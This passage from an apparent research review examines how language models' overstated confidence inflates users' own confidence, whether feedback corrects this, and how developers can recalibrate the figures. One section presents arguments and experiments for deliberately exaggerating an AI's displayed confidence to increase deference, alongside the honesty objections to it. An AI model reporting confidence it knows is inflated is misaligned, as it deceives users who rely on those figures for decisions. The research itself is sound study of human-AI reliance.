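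A second measure supports the same reading. The researchers also asked each model how likely its facts and its reasoning were to be right, and multiplied the two probabilities. On the full set, this product spread GPT-4o's confidence more widely and cut β from 2.57 to 1.54, but it separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before (its correlation with correctness was 0.26 against 0.27). This result also fits with *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, by Xu, Wen and colleagues, which found that the confidence of GPT-4o and two other models responded less to the difficulty of a question than people's does.

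A user can easily misread these confidence figures. For GPT-4o, a seemingly minor drop in confidence from 95% to 85% goes with a fall of about 26 points in accuracy.

### Real answers, with and without a confidence figure

In the second experiment, Sun and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,161 people. For each of ten questions, people gave an answer and their confidence in it, and could then revise both. A control group saw nothing new before revising. A second group saw a model's answer without an explanation, and a third also saw the model's stated confidence in that answer. The model was GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, chosen at random.

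| | Control | Answer only | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before → after | 64.8% → 65.2% | 63.0% → 69.0% | 62.4% → 69.9% |
| Confidence, before → after | 68.1% → 69.2% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 68.5% → 84.5% |
| Overconfidence, before → after | 3.3 → 4.0 points | 3.7 → 8.7 points | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 points and their overconfidence by 4.2 points relative to the control group. Seeing both the answer and the model's confidence raised accuracy by 7.1 points and overconfidence by 7.6. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of advice could be due to chance, but the difference in overconfidence was significant (p = 0.011). Showing people the model's inflated confidence therefore did not detectably harm their accuracy, but it made them more overconfident.

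The three models were right about 70% of the time on these questions and stated an average confidence of about 92%. People who saw the models' answers and stated confidence ended up as accurate as the models, and their own confidence moved about two-thirds of the way to the models' level.

Only part of the increase in users' overconfidence comes from the models' stated overconfidence. Overconfidence more than doubled even in the answer-only group, who never saw an inflated figure. Showing the models' confidence can account only for the further 3.4 points. Sun and colleagues didn't show anyone a calibrated figure, so it is unknown whether one would have limited people's confidence.

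### Who became overconfident?

Accuracy and overconfidence both rose mostly among people who began with below-median confidence. When these people saw only the model's answer, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points and their overconfidence by 7.0. When they also saw the model's confidence figure, the increases were 11.9 and 14.1 points. Among people who began more confident, accuracy rose by less than three points and overconfidence by less than two.

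Splitting the answers by the model's confidence as well shows where the harm arose. The table gives changes relative to the control group, in percentage points, calculated from Sun and colleagues' estimates.

| Person at the start | Model's confidence | Accuracy, answer only / with confidence | Overconfidence, answer only / with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 90% or less | −3.8 / −2.5 | +18.8 / +22.9 |
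| Unsure | Above 90% | +15.1 / +21.2 | +0.6 / +8.5 |
| Sure | 90% or less | −4.9 / −3.9 | +7.1 / +4.7 |
| Sure | Above 90% | +5.1 / +5.6 | −2.0 / +0.5 |

Answers that a model gave with 90% confidence or less were right only about half the time, no better than guesses. Unsure people still became much more confident after seeing them. Telling people the model's confidence didn't prevent this, probably because a figure such as 85% sounds reassuring to someone who was only 50% sure.

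Unsure people who saw the confidence figure seem to have copied almost all of the model's answers. Their initial answers were right 54% of the time, so copying every answer would have lowered their accuracy by about four points when the model was less confident and raised it by 22 when it was more confident. The observed changes were −2.5 and +21.2 points.

In the table, people who started out sure gained about five points of confidence from the models' more confident answers and lost four or five from the others. Sun and colleagues call these people "immovable", but the two effects seem to have partly cancelled out. Someone who starts at 95% also has little room to become more confident.

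The models in this experiment date from 2024, and some newer ones are better calibrated or even underconfident. When people saw only the model's answers, their overconfidence hardly rose if those answers were usually right, which suggests that accuracy matters too. A more accurate model might therefore inflate its users' confidence less, even if it showed no figure.

### Better answers and worse decisions

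Greater confidence does no harm if a person only has to answer the question, but it can if they also stake something on being right. Suppose someone is about as accurate and confident as the group that saw the models' confidence, and can pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if their answer is correct.

Before the advice, this person is right 62% of the time and believes the figure is 69%. The ticket looks too expensive, so they don't buy it. After the advice, they are right 70% of the time but believe the figure is 85%. They now buy the ticket and lose $5 on average, even though their answers are better. If the ticket cost $60, they would buy it both times, and the advice would raise their average gain from $2 to $10.

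Sun and colleagues' model replaces the fixed price with a choice of how much effort or money *e* to invest. A right answer pays π*e*, a wrong one pays nothing, and the investment costs *k*(*e*). If *p* is the true chance of being right and *b* is the overestimate, the person invests until the next unit costs (*p* + *b*)π, which is what it seems to return. The true expected gain is

$$W = p\,\pi e - k(e)$$

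People who overestimate *p* invest too much. Greater accuracy can make matters worse, because it encourages them to invest still more, at a rising cost per unit.

Whether this happens depends on the costs. If *k*(*e*) is *e*²/2, the gain works out as

$$W = \frac{\pi^2}{2}\,(p^2 - b^2)$$

For a person with the average figures of the group that saw the models' confidence, *p* rises from 0.624 to 0.699 and *b* from 0.061 to 0.146. The gain then rises by about 21%, so the advice helps. In Sun and colleagues' own example, where costs grow exponentially, the same figures make the advice harmful only if the first unit of effort seems to return at most about 20% more than it costs. The danger is therefore greatest for projects that look barely worth starting. The experiment didn't ask people to invest anything, so it can't show how often such losses occur.

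### Does the extra confidence last?

Confidence in an answer reached with an AI's help is different from confidence in one's own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's confidence in their own judgement also moves towards the AI's confidence. They asked 270 people to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was a well-calibrated conventional statistical model, with 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 80.4%.

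In the middle stage, people stated their confidence in their own prediction before seeing the AI's, so the AI's answer to that question could not affect it. Their average confidence was still 0.42 standard deviations closer to the AI's than in the first stage. In the last stage, without the AI, it remained 0.30 standard deviations closer than at the start. Accuracy didn't change, and the AI's role made no significant difference, whether it advised people, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched.

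Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, and this weakened the effect. By the last stage, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

Participants' average accuracy was 64%. Most were already overconfident, but less confident than the AI. For 201 of the 270, moving their confidence towards the AI's meant moving it further from their own accuracy. The shift would help someone who was more overconfident than the AI, but only 25 people were.

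The experiment doesn't establish that the AI caused the shift. No group worked alone throughout, and no group saw an AI with a different level of confidence. Since most people started below 80%, anything that made them more confident, such as practice, would also have brought them closer to the AI. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's level came down, but this could have happened without the AI, because extreme averages tend to become less extreme when measured again. Each stage also had its own fixed set of questions, and one set may have looked easier.

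In Sun and colleagues' experiment, people who regularly saw the models' high confidence figures stated an average confidence of 68.5% before seeing any advice on a question, compared with 68.1% in the control group. This gives no sign that the models' confidence carried over to people's own judgement, although ten questions may be too few for such an effect to develop.

The evidence that people adopt an AI's confidence for a joint answer is stronger. When the AI advised people in the income task, their average confidence in their final answers was within 3.0 points of the AI's, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. This did little harm, because the AI really was right 80% of the time and people usually agreed with it in the end. The same habit is harmful when a model states 92% confidence but is right 70% of the time.

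### Teaching people to judge their own confidence

Users might make better use of advice if they knew how reliable their own judgement was. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the same income task, using another conventional model with well-calibrated confidence.

In Ma and colleagues' first study, 94 people made 20 predictions before and after seeing the AI's advice. Those with worse-calibrated self-confidence had higher rates of both over-reliance (a rank correlation of 0.34) and under-reliance (0.40). People tended to keep wrong answers they were sure of and give up right answers they were unsure of. However, the study used the coarser count based on final answers, so people who were bad at the task would score worse on both measures, and probably on calibration too.

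Their second study compared three ways of improving self-confidence, without any AI, among 241 people:

- One group had to name reasons why their prediction might be wrong.
- Another could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth $1.
- A third first made 20 practice predictions, learned after each one whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

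The first and third methods improved calibration compared with a control group, but betting did not. Naming reasons also made the task more demanding. The control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the two better-calibrated groups did, so feeling well calibrated is a poor guide to actual calibration.

In the third study, 57 people did the practice with feedback and 60 did not, and then both groups used the AI. Feedback reduced under-reliance but had no significant effect on over-reliance. The feedback group's final answers were more accurate, but so were its answers before any advice, which were 78% accurate compared with the AI's 75%. The extra practice may have made people better at predicting income, so the gain doesn't show that better-judged confidence improved their use of advice. When people initially disagreed with the AI, those who had received feedback were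 no more likely to end up with the right answer.

Feedback made people more likely to settle disagreements with the AI by siding with whichever party was more confident, themselves or the AI. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was high on right answers and low on wrong ones, but increased them when the pattern was reversed. Such feedback could therefore increase errors with an overconfident language model. A user who correctly puts their own chance of being right at 65% would defer to a model that states 94%, even on questions where the model is only guessing.

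## Can people learn to correct for a misleading display?

In the photograph study by Li and colleagues, most people did not notice that the AI was overconfident, and warning people did little to improve their answers. They might learn from feedback after every answer how often an AI is right when it gives 80% confidence.

### Fifty answers with feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers tested whether 200 people could learn to correct for a misleading display. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so watching them didn't help. The AI was right half the time, so accepting all its answers would score 50%, and participants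 could do better only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

The researchers generated the confidence figures on the log-odds scale, where a confidence *c* becomes ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)). On this scale 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. They drew the figures for right and wrong answers from two bell curves, two units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving both curves up or down made the AI overconfident or underconfident, and swapping them made low confidence a sign of a right answer.

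| Display | Typical confidence when right / wrong | Best rule: accept if the figure is | Accuracy, first ten rounds → last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% / 27% | above 50% | 62% → 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% / 50% | above 75% | 55% → 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% / 12% | above 25% | 62% → 88% |
| Reversed | 27% / 73% | below 50% | 42% → 69% |

The best cut-off lies halfway between the two curves, two standard deviations from the centre of each. Someone who knew it could judge the AI correctly about 97% of the time. By the last ten rounds, participants were about ten percentage points below that limit with every display except the reversed one.

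Accuracy rose by 24 points even with the standard display, which means much of the improvement came from simply learning to use the figures. But people with the overconfident display started seven points behind and ended level, which suggests that they also learned to correct for the inflation. They accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten.

Li and Steyvers modelled a participant's estimate *v* of the chance that the AI was right as

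$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. After each answer, the model adjusts both in proportion to the surprise, which is the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and *v*. With the overconfident display, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while *w* rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. The estimate passes 50% where the log-odds of *c* equal −*b*/*w*. These values therefore imply that people began by accepting answers above roughly 25% confidence and ended by accepting those above about 66%. The best cut-off was 75%, so they had corrected most of the inflation but were still slightly too trusting.

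Many people never learned to use the reversed display. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of those who saw it were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% for the other displays. In the model, these people ended with a *w* of almost exactly zero, which means they had stopped following the figures but had not learned to read them backwards.

### Noisier confidence

All four displays separated right answers from wrong ones far better than language models do. With the overconfident display, the bell curves imply that an answer shown at 80% was right about 95% of the time, and one shown at 70% about 26% of the time. The AUROC was above 0.99 for all but the reversed display, compared with the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in published work on factual questions. If the experiment's bell curves had overlapped enough to put the AUROC in that range, even the best rule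 would have scored only 64% to 77%.

The overlap would also make the best rule harder to find. At an AUROC of 0.70, about 64% of the answers above the best cut-off would be right, compared with 36% of those below it. Over 50 answers, that difference is only about twice its standard error, so even a careful learner could miss it.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used somewhat noisier figures. Their simulated AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. Participants saw its answers to 60 invented questions, bet up to ten cents on whether each answer was right, and learned the result each time. The best betting rule would have been right about 91% of the time, and participants were right 89% of the time.

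Another group saw the same kind of display, except that the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly, with 70% to 100% confidence. Those five errors lowered the average bet from seven cents to five, and people earned 4.0 cents per question afterwards instead of 5.2. In a further experiment, after the 40th question, people who had seen five such errors again judged the answers almost as accurately as people who had seen none (90% correct, compared with 92%). But they still bet less, an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

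The mistrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets on the other subject also fell, by a little over half as much. Language models can be overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on reading questions, so a user who learns to distrust a model's figures on one subject may reject good answers on another.

Sometimes feedback appears to have no effect. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did 30 tasks each, covering grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, their estimate didn't change.

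People may still have learned something in the two-thirds of cases where their reported estimate didn't change. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. One more right answer should raise their estimate by less than three points, and a wrong one should lower it by about six. A person who rounds to the nearest ten could take in the feedback and still report the same number. Biswas and colleagues likewise warn that an unchanged report may hide a small change in belief.

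A user who has their own opinion must also learn how to combine it with the AI's. With five levels of self-confidence and 11 levels of AI confidence, there are 55 combinations, so 50 answers give less than one example of each. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measured the difficulty by regret, which is the total loss compared with someone who knows the best rule from the start. For yes-or-no decisions, they proved that no learning method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than

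$$\sqrt{|H| \cdot |B| \cdot T}$$

where |*H*| and |*B*| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels and *T* is the number of decisions.

The problem is easier if the two kinds of confidence are aligned, meaning that the chance of a "yes" never falls when either the person or the AI becomes more confident that the answer is "yes". The person then needs only one cut-off for each level of self-confidence, or five in this example, and the number of AI levels no longer matters. These proofs concern ideal learning methods, and people may do worse.

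An AI's confidence can be calibrated without being aligned with the user's own confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that a rational person may be unable to find the best decision rule even when the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated. In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game with AI advice and found that the advice tended to be more useful when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with the players' own.

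### The case for exaggerating on purpose

If people give good advice too little weight, a designer could exaggerate the AI's confidence instead of waiting for them to learn. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou first argued for this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022).

Suppose a person follows an AI only when its confidence exceeds their own by more than ten points. The person is 65% sure of one answer, and the AI gives another with an accurate confidence of 70%. The AI is more likely to be right, but the person ignores it. Showing 76% instead would change their mind. The ideal exaggeration is just large enough to make the person switch when the AI is more likely to be right, and zero when the person is.

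Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm or guessing incomes. People marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, then saw advice on the same scale. The advice was presented as an AI's but was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. People could then move their marker, but did so only about half the time.

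The researchers used these data to train one small neural network to predict whether a person would react to the advice and another to predict how far they would move. They then multiplied the log-odds of the AI's confidence by one constant and added another, choosing the constants for which the networks predicted the best final answers. Adding 1, for example, would mean no answer appeared with less than 73% confidence. The AI's recommended answer stayed the same.

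New participants saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration increased final accuracy on most of the four tasks in the United States, and by an average of 5.2 points on two of them in Britain. With both countries combined, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix suggests why this worked. About 100 people dated paintings with one of four displays, two of which showed the same confidence for every answer. Adjusted for people's first responses, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original figures, 28.5 with the tuned exaggeration and 29.1 with constant high confidence. The constant figure worked as well as the tuned one, though it couldn't help people tell which answers to trust. The benefit probably came from people following the AI more often, since it was right on 90% of the paintings. They would have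 done even better by copying it every time.

Exaggeration therefore helps only when the AI is better than its users and they follow it too rarely. The AI outperformed unaided people by 26 points on paintings and 17 on cities, where exaggeration helped most, but by only five to eight points on the other two tasks. To know how much to exaggerate, the designer also needs an accurate model of how users behave and original confidence figures that are calibrated or can be calibrated first. A language model that already overstates its confidence doesn't meet this last condition.

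Misleading displays also raise a question of honesty. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users and write that their method is not suitable for practical use. A user who has to explain a decision to a patient or a court needs to know the real probability, even if an inflated one would have led to the same choice.

Users may also adapt. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the AI was about 80% accurate but gave no feedback on individual answers, and they assumed people's behaviour would not change. Participants in *Learning to Trust* did receive feedback, and within 50 answers they had largely stopped taking inflated figures at face value. If users discount an exaggerated display, the designer has to exaggerate more to get the same effect. Exaggeration also produces more of the confident errors that made people bet less in the experiment by Dhuliawala and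 colleagues. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the two studies, because Vodrahalli and colleagues did not examine what happens over time.

### A cautious display that taught people better

Seeing an AI's probabilities may also affect how people judge probabilities without it. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked 300 novices to estimate the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Participants judged 100 images and saw the true answer after each. They then judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged images with neither feedback nor AI.

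The AI was an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for that accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than 80% of the images. The last group saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast". The table compares people's judgements before they saw the AI's output and after they stopped seeing it. The Brier scores are approximate sums of the components that the researchers report.

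| Display | ECE | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.206 → 0.159 | 70% → 74% | 0.255 → 0.223 |
| Recalibrated | 0.208 → 0.216 | 69% → 72% | 0.253 → 0.257 |
| Category only | 0.214 → 0.215 | 67% → 70% | 0.270 → 0.265 |

Half of the cells were blasts, so someone who always stated 50% would have scored 0.25. At first, all three groups classified about 70% of the cells correctly but scored slightly worse than 0.25 because they gave too many extreme probabilities. Only the group that saw the cautious display ended up clearly better than 0.25.

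That group became less extreme in general, but didn't learn which cells deserved more certainty. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in all three groups. Hegeman and colleagues also corrected each person's judgements for their overall tendency to exaggerate. The corrected judgements were only slightly more informative after the AI than before, with no obvious difference between the groups.

The results show a conflict between teaching and accurate reporting. An AI that is right 94% of the time should be nearly certain about most images, so a novice who is right 70% of the time can't learn suitable caution by copying it. Hegeman and colleagues also cite Vodrahalli and colleagues' finding that exaggeration can improve joint decisions, so the best display for making a decision now may be the opposite of the best one for learning. They reject covert misreporting and think the AI's calibrated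 probability should remain available, with any altered figure openly identified as a teaching aid.

The miscalibrated display that helped in this experiment was underconfident, so the result doesn't support inflating confidence. People seem to have picked up the AI's general level of certainty, much as they did in Li and colleagues' income task. If so, users could learn to be more extreme from an overconfident language model, although this experiment didn't test one. It also tested people within a single session, so we don't know whether the improvement lasts.

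### What does feedback improve?

To correct for a misleading display, a user has to notice that the confidence is inflated, work out how much to reduce it, and judge which individual answers are wrong. The evidence is strongest for the second step. In Li and Steyvers's study, most people given immediate feedback and a clear signal corrected for a display that was consistently too high or too low. They probably noticed the inflation too, but the study measured only whether they accepted the AI's answers, and a person can learn a new cut-off for accepting answers without being able to explain why it works.

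Feedback does much less to help people find individual errors. In *Learning to Trust*, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but only by making fuller use of the confidence figures. Rescaling those figures can't add information they lack. For example, if an AI is right 70% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71 and the same bell-curve pattern as before, someone who used its confidence perfectly would judge 72% of its answers correctly, while someone who accepted every answer would be correct on 70%. The person using confidence perfectly would still accept about three-quarters of the wrong answers. To catch more errors, users need to know something about the subject or check the answers.

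Everyday users rarely get feedback as complete as this. Corvelo Benz and colleagues assume in their proofs that the user finds out what the right decision would have been, whatever they chose. This is realistic for a trader, who can see how a share performed without buying it, and sometimes for a doctor, who may start an antibiotic before the laboratory results arrive. But someone who asks a chatbot about history or the law may never learn that the answer was wrong.

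The feedback users get may also be biased, because people are more likely to check answers they doubt and so may miss the confidently stated errors they would learn the most from. A correction learned from one kind of question or an older model may also be wrong for other questions or newer models.

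## What can be corrected in the model's figures, and how should they be shown?

A user may need dozens of answers with feedback to learn how far to discount an AI's confidence. A developer can learn this in advance from many more questions and show everyone the corrected figure.

### Recalibrating on questions with known answers

To recalibrate a model, the developer asks it questions with known answers and records each stated confidence and whether the answer was right. The developer then fits a mapping from stated confidence to the chance of being right, and software applies it to every new figure before anyone sees it. (Conformal prediction similarly uses known answers to widen ranges.)

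Two kinds of mapping are common. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac + b)}}$$

where *c* is the stated confidence, *ĉ* is the corrected one, and *a* and *b* are the numbers that best fit the known outcomes. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps, which can have any shape as long as the corrected figure never falls when the stated one rises.

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer and gets 140 of 200 questions with known answers right. Either mapping, fitted to those results, turns 95% into 70%. If 70 of the next 100 answers are right, the correction removes 25 points of overconfidence and lowers the Brier score from 0.2725 to 0.21. But the 30 wrong answers carry the same 70% as the right ones, so the AUROC is still 0.5.

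The correction can still change decisions. The simple user from the first section follows the AI whenever its figure is above their own accuracy. If that user is right 80% of the time, they would follow every answer shown at 95% and be right 70% of the time. If the display showed 70%, they would keep their own answers and be right 80% of the time. A user who is right 60% of the time would follow the AI in both cases. In this example, recalibration helps only people whose own accuracy is between 70% and 95%.

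The mapping also depends on the mix of questions. The invented AI in the first section was right on 90% of familiar topics and 40% of obscure ones, which made 70% overall. If it stated 95% for every answer, recalibration would lower that figure to 70%. But for a user who asked about obscure topics four times out of five, only half of the answers would be right. The recalibrated figure would be 20 points too high, and the user couldn't tell from the stated figure, which would still be 95%.

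Xu, Dahmani and colleagues applied both mappings to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence. They fitted the mappings on 634 questions and tested them on 952 others from the same eight sets, which included graduate-level science, reading comprehension and the detection of deceptive behaviour. The last row of the table is calculated from the model's accuracy.

| Figure shown | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
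| Stated confidence | 0.182 | 0.211 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.048 | 0.179 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.077 | 0.174 |
| 68.9% for every answer | 0 | 0.214 |

Accuracy was 68.9% throughout, because recalibration doesn't change the answers. Before recalibration, the model's figures had a Brier score barely better than giving 68.9% for every answer. The figures contained useful information about which answers were right, but miscalibration cancelled out most of the improvement this made to the Brier score. The researchers chose isotonic regression for the rest of their study because it had the better Brier score, despite its higher ECE.

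The results were very different on the three sets about deception, where the task was to judge from a transcript whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini was right on 76.8% of these 306 transcripts, but every confidence measure tested had an AUROC close to 0.5. Recalibration cut ECE from about 0.25 to about 0.05. The best corrected figures had Brier scores of about 0.18, the same as giving 76.8% confidence for every answer. A developer who looked only at ECE would think the problem was solved, but the corrected figures still gave users no help in finding the wrong answers.

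### Asking for confidence without an answer

Another approach is to change how the software asks for confidence. Presenting an answer as the user's instead of the model's own lowers the model's confidence in it. Answer-Free Confidence Estimation leaves the answer out of the confidence prompt. Xu, Wen and colleagues showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, and they used a separate prompt to ask for the answers.

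They tested three models from 2024 on physics, chemistry and biology. The school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert ones from GPQA, a set written by PhD holders and students. The table compares ECE for the ordinary request, where the model gives its answer and confidence together, and for the answer-free method. Each figure is an average over the three subjects.

| Model | High school | College | Expert |
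|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.171 → 0.140 | 0.214 → 0.127 | 0.425 → 0.168 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.247 → 0.159 | 0.257 → 0.094 | 0.491 → 0.161 |
| GPT-4o | 0.120 → 0.101 | 0.201 → 0.139 | 0.373 → 0.157 |

The improvement was greatest on the expert questions, where the models had been most overconfident. The researchers report that GPT-4o's average ECE fell by 58.4%, but their results table swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude. The individual results show that average ECE fell by 43% for GPT-4o, from 0.232 to 0.132, and by 58% for Claude.

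On easy questions, the method often made calibration worse. With the ordinary request, the models answered 87% to 96% of the school and college biology questions correctly. The method raised ECE in five of the six comparisons, including from 0.014 to 0.171 for Llama-3-70B on college biology. The researchers acknowledge that the method can cause underconfidence on easier tasks. Only GPT-4o's confidence clearly became more responsive to difficulty. The other two models' confidence stayed fairly flat across difficulty levels and mostly just moved down, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones.

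Some of the improvement could come from estimating a total instead of rating each answer. One comparison method, in which the models answered ten questions and then estimated how many they had got right, helps to separate this effect from that of leaving out the answers. On the expert questions, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.281 with this method, about midway between the ordinary request and the answer-free one. Claude's was 0.502, no better than with the ordinary request, so for Claude the improvement came from leaving out the answers.

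GPT-4o also answered 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA. With the ordinary request, it got 31% right and its average confidence was 87%. The answer-free method lowered its average confidence to 25%, and it got 36% right. Xu, Wen and colleagues report an ECE of 0.06 for the answer-free method. That can't be correct, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.11 here. Even so, the method replaced 56 points of overconfidence with mild underconfidence.

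A model's estimate that six of its ten answers are right could help someone decide whether to give it a batch of similar questions, but it doesn't show which four answers are likely to be wrong and need checking. The researchers got similar results with groups of five questions, but they don't report asking for estimates on single questions.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Agreement between repeated answers gives each question its own confidence figure. Software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and counts how many answers match the most common one. If 16 of 20 match, agreement is 80%. For open-ended questions, the software must first group answers that mean the same thing. Generating 20 answers takes about 20 times as much computing as generating one, and a wrong answer still gets a high figure if the model makes the same mistake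 every time.

Agreement between repeated answers isn't always a better measure than stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement had twice the resolution of verbal labels for small Qwen models. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5-mini on 191 questions. Measures of agreement had AUROCs of about 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.76 for stated confidence averaged over 20 answers to each question. Averaging stated confidence over only the answers that matched the most common one raised the AUROC to 0.79. The researchers call the 191 questions the full benchmark, but the number of questions and the model's accuracy of about 40% suggest that these are the subset on which the model was least confident. The ranking might differ on ordinary questions.

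Xu, Wen and colleagues also combined agreement with stated confidence, using only three answers per question. On the expert questions, all three models had a higher ECE with this method than with the ordinary request. They report a temperature setting of 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's output. If they used that setting here too, the three answers would usually have agreed, whether right or wrong.

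### Training a small model to report its success rate

Asking a question 20 times is too slow and expensive for many products. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to give similar information in a single answer. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554.

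Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times and counted the right answers, then trained the model to state 5% confidence if none were right, 95% if all ten were, and intermediate figures otherwise. Cacioli calls this signal self-consistency, but it measures correctness rather than agreement, so ten identical wrong answers get a target of 5%. Cacioli reports a near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 for the signal, but a user who asks a new question ten times can't compute it without an answer key.

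The preregistered version failed. Its training data included only the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. Nearly all of these questions had a confidence target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered plan, this result meant the project should stop.

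Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, as an exploratory test outside the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement did not come merely from learning the format.

The model still didn't learn to express degrees of confidence. It stated 5% confidence for 494 answers and 95% for 498, probably because 85% of the training questions had either zero or ten right answers. Of the answers, 22.3% of those at 5% were right, as were 77.1% of those at 95%. Recalibration could correct the stated figures to about 22% and 77%.

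The training also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. Someone who accepted only the answers at 95% would get 384 right and 114 wrong, compared with 572 right and 428 wrong for someone who accepted every answer from the original model. Accuracy had fallen by almost the same amount in the first attempt, which used only questions the model usually got right, so training on wrong answers can't be the only cause.

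On MMLU questions, which were not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the answer format also changed, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects better answers. All these results come from one small model and one training run, but they suggest that confidence training needs plenty of questions the model gets wrong. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning models are better calibrated after training on a wide range of confidence targets.

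### Marking words, reasoning steps or whole answers

A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, and a single percentage can't show which of them is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed markings help. They randomly assigned 192 people without medical jobs to four groups of 48. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared responses from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong, and could open the links in a response or search the web before deciding.

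One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw each word on a red background, which was darker where the word's token probability was lower. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty figure. The last saw a single bar for the whole answer.

| | No marking | Words | Reasoning steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
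| Accuracy of the final answer | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

Marking words significantly increased agreement with the AI but did not improve accuracy. In the paper's text, the estimated increase in acceptance is about six points for both right and wrong answers, while in its results table it is six points for right answers and 11 for wrong ones. Neither set of figures suggests that the markings helped people find errors. A false statement in ordinary wording may have few dark marks, and readers might take that to mean it is reliable, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

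The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking. People who saw it opened links for an estimated 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without markings. The size of the effect on links is uncertain, because the separate estimates for right and wrong answers are much lower than the overall one. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge reliability instead of looking elsewhere. In the earlier medical experiment, verbal hedges seemed to prompt more checking.

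The diagram and the bar also made people less confident in their own answers. That may have been appropriate, since they were right less than two-thirds of the time, but a five-point rating can't show how much confidence was justified.

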